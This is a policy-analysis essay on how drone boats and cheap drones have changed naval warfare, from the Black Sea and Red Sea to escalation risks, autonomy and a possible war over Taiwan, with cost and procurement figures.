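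In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), Antonio Calcara and colleagues argue that drones have not given attackers a general advantage or made weak forces equal to strong ones, because air defenses and electronic warfare can stop them. They see air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones need support from other forces. Their evidence comes mainly from larger aerial drones in wars such as those in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh.

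The American experience in the Red Sea fits this view, as does the success of Russian aircraft against drone boats in 2024. The contest between hiding and finding also describes the Black Sea attacks well, since Ukraine knew where its targets would be and the Russians saw the boats late. But the claim that drones don't help the weak catch up looks wrong for the Black Sea, where a country without a fleet drove a large fleet out of half the sea. Calcara and colleagues could fairly reply that coastal missiles, mines and foreign intelligence were responsible for much of that retreat.

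Pettyjohn also calls the change an evolution rather than a revolution, because drones have not given either side a decisive advantage in the war as a whole. She noted in early 2025 that the sea was the one area where Russia had not yet copied Ukraine's drones. Russia's attack on the *Simferopol* six months later suggests that Ukraine's advantage at sea was temporary too.

Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, thinks the dispute over offense and defense misses the main change. An army must gather its forces to take or hold ground, but a large gathering attracts attacks on a battlefield full of cheap drones. He concludes that forces must spread out, come together briefly to fight, and spread out again.

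This advice suits the Russian fleet, which crowded into Novorossiysk and took repeated damage there in 2026. It suits the US Navy less well. Hughes accepts that concentrating ships can make sense when they have strong long-range defenses and can protect one another. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an army can also replace cheap drones quickly, while a navy depends on its large ships surviving.

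In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe instead ask who gains when both sides invest more in the same weapons. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increased investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a defender with few troops leaves gaps in its front line, but one with enough can cover all of it.

A simple calculation shows when the same pattern could appear in attacks on ships, which their paper doesn't model. The calculation starts with ten attackers and one defensive layer that stops 40% of them, then increases both sides equally. The defender can grow by adding layers that every attacker must pass, or by adding guns that each deal with a separate group of ten attackers.

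| Size of both sides | Attackers | Leakers if the defender adds layers | Leakers if it adds guns for separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2× | 20 | 7.2 | 12 |
| 4× | 40 | 5.2 | 24 |
| 8× | 80 | 1.3 | 48 |

If the defender adds layers, the number of attackers that get through rises slightly and then falls sharply, as we would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument. If it instead adds guns that each cover a separate group of attackers, the number keeps rising. Extra spending therefore favors the defender only if each new defense can engage every attacker without becoming saturated and the layers don't fail together.

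The fighting in the Black Sea roughly followed the first pattern for a while. Ukraine's early attacks failed, larger ones succeeded, and then Russia added aircraft that cut the boats' chance of surviving the trip to a tenth. But Ukraine responded with boats that could shoot down the aircraft, removing that layer of defense instead of trying to get past it. The war is a poor test of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument, which is about having more of the same weapons, because both sides keep inventing new ones.

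### Sinking ships, denying waters and controlling them

A side denies waters when it makes them too dangerous for the enemy to use, and controls them when it can use them itself and keep the enemy out. Cheap weapons have been better at denying waters than at controlling them, partly because an attacker can do so without destroying much. In the Red Sea, even a small risk made many shipowners leave.

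Rear Admiral Mike Mattis told the CSIS audience that Ukraine had four aims at sea: to prevent a landing, missile attacks from ships, a blockade, and Russian resupply by sea. By his account in February 2025, no landing had taken place, and Ukraine was exporting more grain than at the start of the war. Russian ships were still firing cruise missiles but came out only briefly to do so. Russia had moved its shipments to Syria from the Black Sea to the Baltic, which lengthened the voyage from 5–7 days to 12–14.

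Drone boats contributed to several of these results without sinking anything. Mattis said that Russia had to send up 20 to 30 helicopters and planes whenever it suspected a boat was in the Black Sea. If 25 aircraft each fly for two hours at an assumed $5,000 an hour, even a false alarm costs Russia $250,000, as much as one drone boat.

Denial is much easier in a small sea. Mattis thinks Ukraine's methods could work in the Baltic or the Taiwan Strait, but probably not in the Philippine Sea, which he put at a million square miles. A drone boat cruising at 40 kilometers per hour needs 75 minutes to reach a ship 50 kilometers away. In that time, a ship making 30 knots could move anywhere within a circle of about 15,000 square kilometers. If the boat starts 500 kilometers away, the circle is 100 times larger. In narrow waters, the coast cuts off much of the circle, and observers ashore can watch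 the rest.

Controlling a ship or a waterway takes more than denying its use to an enemy. Drone boats could disable the *Magic Seas*, but the Houthis needed men to board it. Iran made the Strait of Hormuz dangerous but couldn't stop American destroyers from using it, and the destroyers couldn't make it safe for every cargo ship.

Ukraine came closest to gaining control, because its merchant ships returned to the western Black Sea after the Russian fleet withdrew. But Mattis said Russia kept damaging the grain ports there with Shahed drones, which Ukraine's drone boats and coastal anti-ship missiles could do little to stop.

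## Effects on escalation

When Russian gunners destroy a Ukrainian drone boat, no Ukrainian sailors die. That could help contain a war, because the attacker has no dead to avenge, or spread it, because leaders can order attacks they would never have sent a crew to carry out. Escalation can mean more intense fighting, or fighting in more places and against more kinds of targets. The war between Russia and Ukraine was already intense when the drone boats appeared, so their effects are easiest to see in the spread of attacks to new places and targets.

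### Two arguments about drones

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, uses the two incidents to introduce an argument called "remote-controlled restraint". (They are not a clean comparison, since the jet was the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down in a month.)

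One argument is that losing a drone gives leaders less practical reason to strike back than losing people would, and makes them less angry. They can also keep the loss quiet more easily, because the enemy has no body or prisoner to display. When Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of bombs.

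The opposing argument is that drones make it too easy to start a confrontation. Leaders are more willing to order an attack when none of their own crew can die, and they can deny it more easily. Drones can also attack in places that a country's ships and pilots could never reach.

Both arguments can be right. In an earlier version of the paper, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make countries use force more often but make each crisis less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg's later book, as described in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" and warns that leaders who see them as cheap may get into more confrontations.

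The overall risk of escalation depends on how much drones reduce the risk per attack and how much they increase the number of attacks. Suppose a country would order four crewed raids a year, each with a 10% chance of setting off a wider conflict. The chance of at least one wider conflict that year would be 34%. If the country instead ordered 20 drone attacks, each with a 4% chance, the yearly risk would rise to 56%. The chance per attack would have to fall to about 2% to keep the yearly risk at 34%.

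### The war games

Lin-Greenberg tested the restraint argument in a wargame with 28 national security professionals who had military experience, half of whom had worked in air defense or with drones. They played in seven teams of three to five. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia shoots down an American reconnaissance plane over a neighboring US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia.

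Four randomly chosen teams learned that the plane was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander.

| Aircraft lost | Teams | Recommended military strikes | Planned to send forces for the wreckage or remains |
|---|---|---|---|
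| Predator drone | 4 | 0 | 1, but only "if easy" |
| Crewed MC-12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force, because they feared that doing nothing would invite more attacks. But as one team concluded, "We are not going to war over a Predator."

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the three teams that recommended strikes would have been exactly the three that had lost a crew only 1 time in 35. So the effect is probably real, though seven teams are far too few to measure its size.

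Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so they were not reacting only to deaths.

The games are limited because the players were mostly soldiers and airmen advising a commander, not presidents who had to consider voters. Nobody played Katunia either, so the games show how a team first responded but not what Katunia would have done next. In another game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders who expect no retaliation may be more willing to shoot drones down.

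### Drones that kill sailors

The experiments concern how a country responds when it loses a drone. In an attack on a warship, the attacker expects to lose the drone, and the people at risk are the ship's crew. Remote-controlled restraint therefore predicts that Ukraine won't retaliate over a sunken drone boat, which was already expected, but it gives no reason to expect restraint from Russia when a drone boat kills sailors.

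The games in which four Americans died are a better guide to that, and all three teams in those games chose to strike. The players were still cautious, and one team targeted a single missile launcher to avoid "flaring things up". But nothing in the results suggests that a navy would tolerate a drone attack more than a missile attack that did the same harm. Anti-ship missiles have no crew either, so attackers could already strike a ship without risking their own people.

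US responses to Iran around the Strait of Hormuz fit this distinction. When Iran captured two US underwater drones in September 2026, the US military dismissed one of them as an outdated model. One of Lin-Greenberg's players had similarly joked that Katunia was helping the United States retire its old drones. But when Iran fired missiles and drones at three destroyers in May, US forces bombed the launch sites, even though nothing had hit the ships. The comparison is rough because the May attack also involved missiles and small boats, and the two countries had been at war weeks earlier.

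### Tankers and reprisals

On November 28, 2025, Ukrainian drone boats hit two empty tankers, the *Kairos* and the *Virat*, off Turkey's northern coast. Ukraine said both belonged to the "shadow fleet", ships that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Turkey protested because the attacks took place in its exclusive economic zone, where it controls the natural resources but foreign ships may sail freely.

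On December 2 President Vladimir Putin threatened more strikes on Ukrainian ports and shipping, and said the most extreme response would be to cut Ukraine off from the sea. Less than two weeks later, a Russian Shahed drone hit the Turkish-owned cargo ship *Cenk-T* in the port of Chornomorsk, near Odesa, doing little damage.

| Date | Ship | Place | Weapon | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 28–29, 2025 | Tankers *Kairos* and *Virat* | Off northern Turkey | Drone boats | Ukraine claimed it |
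| December 2, 2025 | Tanker *Midvolga 2* | Off northern Turkey | Probably a drone | Ukraine denied it |
| December 11–12, 2025 | Cargo ship *Cenk-T* | Port of Chornomorsk | Shahed | Russia |
| December 18, 2025 | Tanker *Qendil* | Mediterranean | Aerial drones | Ukraine claimed it |
| March 3, 2026 | Gas tanker *Arctic Metagaz* | Mediterranean | Probably a drone boat | Russia blamed Ukraine |
| July 2026 | More than 100 vessels | Sea of Azov | Aerial drones | Ukraine claimed it |
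| October 6, 2026 | Tanker *Aframax Rio* | Off Sochi | Drone boats | Presumably Ukraine |
| November 21, 2026 | Cargo ship *Sparta II* | Gulf of Finland | Drones | Ukraine confirmed it |

The attack on the *Cenk-T* looks like a reprisal, since Putin had just threatened one. It is harder to tell how much of Russia's later campaign was retaliation. In November 2026 The Maritime Executive reported that Russia was deepening its attacks on Black Sea shipping. One abandoned bulk carrier, the *Emil*, had drifted hundreds of miles over a month into Bulgaria's economic zone. But Russia had bombed Ukraine's grain ports for years before Ukraine began its campaign against the shadow fleet in late 2025, and it would have had good reason to attack this trade anyway.

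The tanker attacks better support the argument that drones tempt leaders. Within about eight months, Ukraine's campaign grew from two tankers to more than 100 vessels in one month. The United States could have discouraged the attacks, but US and Ukrainian officials have said the Trump administration did not object to attacks on the shadow fleet.

They also suggest one reason the reactions have stayed fairly mild. All 94 people aboard the *Kairos*, the *Arctic Metagaz*, the *Aframax Rio* and the *Sparta II* got off alive. If anger over deaths drives retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg argues, a tanker attack that killed 20 Indian or Turkish sailors might have provoked a much stronger reaction.

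### Libya and the Gulf of Finland

The sinking of the *Merkury* brought the war into Libya, which has two rival governments. Officers in the east blamed a Ukrainian base in the west, which the UN-backed government in Tripoli controls. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Russian Warship Struck in Libya in Alleged Ukrainian Drone Boat Attack* that Ukraine is thought to keep forces there. Russia had already accused Ukraine of attacking the *Arctic Metagaz* from Libya in March, calling the attack terrorism and piracy.

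Höller describes Libya as "particularly fertile ground" for a confrontation between Russia and Ukraine. Eastern forces could use the accusation that the boats came from western Libya to justify attacking it, whether or not the accusation is true. In the first days after the sinking, though, reports mentioned accusations by the eastern side but no attacks, and Russia's Defense Ministry did not immediately comment.

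The Gulf of Finland is more dangerous because two NATO members, Finland and Estonia, share it with Russia. After the attack on the corvette *Naro-Fominsk* on November 11, Finland told Ukraine that the narrow gulf was especially sensitive, according to Ilkka-Pohjalainen's *Häkkänen* (2026). Estonia contacted Ukraine about a possible violation of Estonian airspace, which Ukraine had not asked to use. Finland's military nevertheless called the situation in the area stable, according to Reuters' *Finland Says it Detects Strike on Russian Warship in Baltic Sea* (2026).

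The warning did not stop the attacks. On November 21, drones hit the *Sparta II*, which belongs to a shipping company linked to Russia's defense ministry. Unlike the corvette, which had been in Russian waters, this ship was in international waters. It drifted, burning, into Finnish waters. *Drone-Hit Russian Cargo Ship Leaves Finnish Waters Despite Sanctions Hold* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Finnish, Estonian and Russian vessels fought the fire together. Finland held the ship because its owner was under EU sanctions, then let a Russian vessel tow it away because the damaged ship was a danger to the gulf.

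Russia called the attacks terrorism and urged countries in the region to discourage them. Those countries disagreed about how to respond:

- Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, wrote that Ukraine "has the right to fight back", according to Inquisitr's *Finnish Border Guard directs ship rescue after drone strike* (2026). But President Alexander Stubb later said Finland did not want Ukraine to attack Russian ships in the Baltic, even in international waters.
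- Estonia's foreign minister defended Ukraine's right to self-defense and said the threat to Estonia had not increased, as Daily Baltic's *Tsahkna says Gulf of Finland strike is fallout from Ukraine's self-defence* (2026) reports.
- Germany and Norway opposed the strikes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva.

President Zelenskyy was not persuaded. He considers Russian-flagged ships, and any ships carrying weapons or sanctioned cargo, legitimate targets in international waters, according to Xinhua's *Finnish president opposes Ukrainian strikes on Russia ships in Baltic Sea* (2026).

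The timing was awkward for Finland. NV's *Stubb and Støre assured Putin NATO would keep Baltic Sea open* (2026) reports that in October Finland's President Stubb and Norway's prime minister had tried to convince Putin that NATO had no plans to blockade the Baltic. Repeated attacks on Russian ships there could make that promise harder for Russia to believe, even though NATO isn't carrying out the attacks.

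Ukraine has no port on the Baltic and could hardly have sent a crewed warship there, so these attacks support the claim that drones let countries fight in more places. The attacks have not drawn another state into the war so far, but this is weak evidence that using drones makes states more restrained, because Finland and Estonia support Ukraine, and Russia has strong reasons to avoid a war with NATO whatever weapon hits its ships.

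### What autonomy could add

Most of the drones in these attacks probably had human operators, so there is little evidence about how autonomy affects escalation. Lin-Greenberg, quoted by MIT SHASS, treats this as an open question.

An autonomous drone could hit the wrong ship. This would be especially serious in the Gulf of Finland, where Finnish and Russian merchant ships use the same channel. No case of software choosing the wrong ship is publicly known, but drones have gone badly astray even when software wasn't choosing their targets, like the Ukrainian boat that exploded in a Romanian port in June 2026. Software could also repeat an error across a group of boats, while an operator's mistake usually affects only one.

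The attacking government could blame a drone strike on a malfunction, which might give both sides a way to back down. But the victim would have to believe the explanation, and a government that had attacked on purpose would give the same one.

An operator can turn a drone boat away if a ferry crosses its path or leaders agree to a ceasefire, but only while the link to the boat works. The trip to Novorossiysk takes about 17 hours, so a boat without a link could sink a ship hours after both sides had stopped fighting, and the victim might reasonably see the attack as a betrayal. Naval mines and drones on fixed routes already carry this risk. No drone attack on a ship is publicly known to have gone ahead after the attacker tried to call it off.

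Doubt about who carried out an attack is already common. Ukraine denied hitting the *Midvolga 2*, which was carrying sunflower oil, and accused Russia of staging the attack. Finnish officials could say only that Ukraine had probably attacked the *Sparta II* until Zelenskyy confirmed it three days later. Autonomy could make attackers harder to identify by removing the radio signals that help investigators trace a drone, though investigators would often still have wreckage. Ukraine has usually wanted credit for its attacks, so they are a poor guide to what a more secretive country might do.

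Defenders under time pressure have fired on their own side, as the *Gettysburg* did in the Red Sea and Russian air defenses did on the night of the attack on the *Naro-Fominsk*. NATO fighters were in the air watching the gulf that night. A Russian crew could mistake one for an attacker, or a stray drone could head for Finland. The corvette was roughly 50 kilometers from the Finnish coast, a distance that a drone as fast as a Shahed would cover in about 17 minutes and a jet-powered one in about 6.

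Finland has tried to make mistakes by its forces less dangerous. In July 2026 it closed part of the gulf to ships and aircraft during Ukrainian raids on St. Petersburg so that it could safely shoot down stray drones, according to the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. No publicly known clash between Russia and NATO has resulted from such a mistake. More autonomous drones could make a clash more likely even if none malfunctioned, because crews have to decide within minutes how to respond to each unidentified drone over the gulf.

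## What the attacks imply for the military balance as AI improves

Drones have so far changed the balance at sea most for Ukraine, which had almost no fleet to lose and a large enemy fleet within reach. The United States and China can buy the same drones, along with the missiles, aircraft and radars that stop them. The benefit of better AI to the weaker side would depend on which of its shortages AI can make up for.

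### Who can build the weapons and find the targets

| What the attacker needs | Ukraine | Houthis | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines and parts | Civilian engines, cheap Chinese parts | Supplies from Iran | Own industry, no Chinese drone parts | Own industry |
| Satellite links for boats | Starlink, run by an American company | None known | Own and commercial satellites | Own satellites |
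| Factories | Millions of small drones a year | Small workshops and Iranian deliveries | Tens of thousands of small drones on order | World's largest commercial drone industry |
| Ways to find ships | Agents, aerial drones, allied intelligence | Public tracking signals, Iranian help, coastal observers | Satellites, aircraft, ships | Satellites, aircraft, ships |

Engines are easier to get for a drone boat than for a warship. The Snake Island Institute notes that Russia planned six new frigates for the Black Sea but received only three, because Ukraine stopped delivering their gas turbines after 2014. Ukraine has powered drone boats with jet-ski engines.

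The motors, batteries and chips for small aerial drones come largely from China. Roblin (2026) explains in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* that Russia and Ukraine use these parts to build millions of drones a year, while US law keeps them out of American military drones. Sanctions have not cut off Iran's supply. Eric Lob told Newsweek that Iran is "quite adept" at getting civilian parts with military uses.

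Satellite links and targeting intelligence are much harder to get. Better AI could partly replace the satellite link and the pilot who now has to ride in a Houthi boat until its attack run. But a camera on a boat sees only a few kilometers, so someone still has to send the boat to the right area. Armed groups would therefore gain most near coasts they hold, and mostly against merchant ships, which rarely have defenses.

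Large navies also benefit from drones. Urban (2026), in *America's Drone Fleet*, credits American drone boats, aircraft and underwater drones with helping more ships through the Strait of Hormuz. He also estimates that the United States has lost about 45 Reaper aircraft at £30 million each, or £1.35 billion. The Reapers were expensive, but Iran captured no pilots when it shot them down.

### What better AI would do for attackers

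Target locks already work on land, so the best-supported benefit of better AI is that drone boats would depend less on radio links. Satellite owners would also have less power over them. The company that runs Starlink, for example, couldn't stop a Ukrainian, Russian or Iranian boat by cutting off a connection it no longer needed.

Software could also help a group of boats arrive together. In the earlier example of a ship with two guns, boats were five times as likely to get through when they arrived at four times the rate. A clock and a good autopilot could handle much of the timing. AI would help more if the ship turned or some boats sank and the remaining boats had to change their plan without an operator.

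No public evidence shows software coordinating an attack on a warship in this way. CNA's *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), which examines Chinese military writings from 2020 to 2024, finds that China is developing autonomous swarms and might use them in a landing on Taiwan or a blockade. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center, surveyed patents because China has not published a swarm doctrine. Both studies are better evidence of China's aims than of its drones' abilities. According to The Washington Times (2025), the institute judged in another report that Chinese swarm tactics were unfinished but more likely to appear in a war soon than tactics pairing drones with crewed aircraft.

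Recognizing ship types could matter even more. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell 2026), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study, proposes that Taiwan's long-range drones attack any ship they meet. Picking out the most valuable ships would require live tracking and long-range links, which Chinese jamming would probably cut.

Suppose 30 of the 300 vessels in an invasion fleet are large landing ships. If ten drones each hit a ship at random, they hit one landing ship on average. If software can steer 60% of the hits to landing ships, the drones hit six. Without that software, the attacker would need six times as many drones to do the same damage to the landing force.

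There is little evidence that cheap drones can do this at sea, beyond what Ukraine's security service claims about its newest boats. China would also try to fool the software with radar reflectors and false heat sources. Pettyjohn and Campbell suggest a simpler method for underwater drones, in which they let the first few ships pass before attacking, as some naval mines do.

### What better AI would do for defenders

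AI could help a crew notice a drone boat earlier. If software recognized a Magura among the waves at 10 kilometers instead of 3, the crew would have nearly eight minutes to respond instead of just over two. That is enough time to bring in a helicopter already flying nearby. But software can't detect a boat beyond the radar horizon, and there are no public combat figures for how much it extends detection range.

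The evidence on assigning interceptors comes from simulations. In Allen's study, most of the improvement came from a coordinator that used ordinary optimization rather than machine learning, so navies don't need to wait for better AI to get it. In a real attack, the coordinator wouldn't know where every drone was, so AI might help more by working out which radar contacts are drones than by assigning interceptors to them.

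Cheap interceptor drones have the strongest combat record. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that one type, the $15,000 Surveyor, has shot down thousands of Russian Gerans over Ukraine. Two Surveyors cost 0.86 times as much as one $35,000 Shahed, while two SM-2s cost 145 times as much. Pettyjohn and Campbell don't give the number of misses, but a defender could fire four Surveyors at each drone and still spend less than twice as much as the attacker.

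The Surveyor is fast enough to catch a Shahed but not a jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometers per hour. The study gives its speed as 175 miles per hour (about 280 kilometers per hour) in one place and 175 kilometers per hour in another, but only the first makes sense, because the second is slower than a Shahed. No public record shows the Surveyor defending a ship at sea.

If such interceptors work from ships, slow aerial drones will lose much of their price advantage, while drone boats and underwater drones would keep more of theirs. AI could therefore help ships defend against aerial drones but make attacks on or under the water more effective.

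### A war over Taiwan

The Taiwan Strait is about 170 kilometers wide, so a drone boat at cruising speed could cross it in a little over four hours. Distance would not stop Taiwan from copying Ukraine's methods, but it would be a serious problem for the United States. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) concludes that American drones would need long range and endurance, which would make them more expensive. The American LUCAS drone can fly about 800 kilometers, but Guam is about 2,700 kilometers from Taiwan.

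Pettyjohn and Campbell assume that Taiwan fights alone and that jamming is heavy. Their plan has four zones:

| Distance from Taiwan's coast | Main weapons | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 80–40 km | Long-range drones, drone boats, underwater drones, cruise missiles | Damage ships and use up their interceptors |
| 40–5 km | Mines laid by drones, salvos of 15–20 attack drones | Slow and scatter the landing craft |
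| Last 5 km | Small drones, rockets, short missiles | Destroy landing craft |
| Beach | Mines, small drones, machine guns | Keep troops from moving inland |

By one estimate, a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. At $35,000 each, the drones would cost $1.2–1.8 million per ship hit. That is very cheap, but a drone with a 50–100-kilogram warhead would probably not sink the ship.

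China has more than 140 major surface warships, and transports, militia boats and decoys would sail with them. Taiwan has bought about 400 Harpoons, enough for eight such raids. Those raids would damage about 80 ships if every launcher survived China's opening bombardment and the later raids did as well as the first.

Taiwan could weaken an invasion by sinking only part of China's fleet. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, China's navy can land 19,000 troops in one trip, so five trips without losses would land 95,000. If Taiwan stopped 20% of the remaining ships on each trip before they landed, the total would fall to about 51,000. China could add civilian ships, but only after it held enough coast to protect them.

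The Black Sea is a poor guide to how many drones would get through in a war over Taiwan. The three Russian ships sunk in early 2024 relied mainly on guns, while Chinese landing ships would sail among destroyers with long-range missiles and jammers. Pettyjohn and Campbell think China could also fly at least 100 fighter sorties every two hours to hunt for launchers. Turkey kept Russia from replacing its losses by closing the Turkish straits to its warships, but nobody could close the Taiwan Strait to Chinese ships in the same way.

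Rough seas would make it harder for small boats to travel and for their cameras to follow a ship. But China would time a landing for calm weather, which would also suit Taiwan's drone boats. China could keep up a blockade through bad weather, however, with warships that stayed farther from the coast.

Other studies are less hopeful about Taiwan's position. *Swarms over the Strait* drew on recent wars and a tabletop exercise, in which participants talked through how each side might fight. It found that China would be better placed to use drones if it invaded than Taiwan or the United States would be, because China already had a large, varied fleet of fairly cheap ones. A later study, CNAS (2025), drew partly on a US-China war game and found American forces unprepared for drone attacks.

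*Drone Swarms and Amphibious Operations* (Kallenborn, 2023) cites RAND war games suggesting that swarms could decide the outcome of a landing. A 2020 RAND report that CNAS summarizes describes one way this could happen. Hundreds of cheap drones would find the invasion fleet and guide American long-range missiles to it, and the missiles would do most of the damage. This seems more plausible than drones defeating the fleet on their own, and it fits the raid estimate, in which missiles account for seven of the ten ships.

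The biggest gap is in manufacturing. Taiwan can build only 8,000–10,000 small drones a year and wants to reach 180,000 by 2028. Pettyjohn and Campbell give two inconsistent figures for Ukraine's output, 200,000 a month and 4.5 million in 2025, but either is hundreds of times Taiwan's. Ukraine can also bring in parts by land during the war, while Taiwan would have to fight mostly with what it had stockpiled.

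Wes Hutto, writing for the Modern War Institute, calls the plan "creative and brilliant" but doubts that Taiwan will carry it out. He argues that its military prefers fighter jets and submarines partly because they make Taiwan look like a sovereign state. Taiwan's two main parties also disagree about whether China is a real threat. He concludes that Taiwan would still need an American commitment. His objection is to Taiwan's politics rather than the weapons, and a crisis could change the politics faster than Taiwan could build the drones.

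### What governments have ordered and received

| Program | Announced goal | Ordered or approved | Delivered or built |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Replicator | Thousands by August 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds by the deadline |
| US Drone Dominance | Over 200,000 by 2027 | About 30,000, with about 60,000 more planned | 13,440 by late August 2026 |
| US attack drones for the Middle East, 2026 | — | — | Over 1,300 |
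| US drone boats and underwater drones for the Middle East, 2026 | — | — | Over 100 |
| US counter-drone systems for the Middle East, 2026 | — | — | Over 24,000 |
| US attack drones for Taiwan | — | 1,011 cleared for sale | — |
| Taiwan's own small drones | 180,000 a year by 2028 | — | 8,000–10,000 a year |

The Pentagon began Replicator in August 2023 to field cheap autonomous drones quickly, mainly with China in mind. The program had fielded only hundreds by summer 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), though MeriTalk reports that thousands more were on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025).

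Drone Dominance buys small one-way attack drones through a series of competitions. Roblin found that five months after the first competition, manufacturers had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones listed on the program's website, and only three of the 11 had delivered their full orders. He blames the delays on a shortage of parts from outside China. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the first order was for about 30,000 drones, so the website may not list all of it. Manufacturers would have to deliver more than four times as fast to reach 200,000 drones by the end of 2027.

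The drones are improving quickly. In the first competition, only 24% flew 10 kilometers, while in the second, all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers. The drones could help defend a Taiwanese beach but couldn't reach ships 80 kilometers offshore.

The deliveries to the Middle East are more relevant to naval warfare. They cost about $782 million, according to a Pentagon statement in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). The average is roughly $31,000 per item, so most of the counter-drone systems are presumably small. At the rate Iran launched drones in the first four days of the war, 1,300 attack drones would last less than three days.

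The United States is also reorganizing its forces. In September 2026 the Navy set up a center to work out how to fight with uncrewed systems (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). The Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command the same month. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command still needs legislation and has a target date of October 2027.

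The United States has cleared the sale of 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 attack drones to Taiwan, according to FlightGlobal. President Lai Ching-te has proposed a special defense budget of NT$1.25 trillion. About NT$900 billion would reportedly go to American weapons and NT$300 billion to Taiwanese ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell want more of the budget to go to drones made in Taiwan.

European governments are looking for cheap defenses. *NATO nations size up an interceptor-drone bazaar where low price is everything* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that by May 2026, sellers of interceptor drones to NATO countries were undercutting one another by thousands of dollars rather than millions. Polish and Taiwanese industry groups agreed in December 2025 to build a supply chain for drones without Chinese parts.

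China publishes much less about its purchases. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed drone boats, large underwater drones, and anti-drone laser and microwave weapons. The parade didn't show whether these systems work or how many China has.

### How long an advantage lasts

Russia adapted within months to the drone boats that sank three of its warships in early 2024. The boats sank no other large warship for more than two and a half years, until the attack on the *Merkury* in a Libyan port, where Russia probably did not expect one. This record supports the skeptics who think much of the early success came from surprise. Another explanation for the gap is that most Russian ships stayed in port, which was itself a gain for Ukraine.

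Drone designs also spread between countries. According to Newsweek, Iran based its attack drones partly on Israeli ones, which derived from a West German model from the Cold War. Russia and the United States now build their own versions of the Iranian design. *Swarms over the Strait* calls Ukraine a "cautionary tale" because it kept inventing new ways to use drones, but Russia adapted and outproduced it.

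Software could spread faster than hardware, since copying it costs almost nothing. A drone boat that washes ashore may carry working targeting software, which the enemy could put on its own drones or study to design better decoys. Encryption might prevent this, and software trained on Russian corvettes would need retraining on new images before it could recognize Chinese landing ships. Even so, a small country could lose a lead in software within months, while a rival's lead in factories would last much longer.
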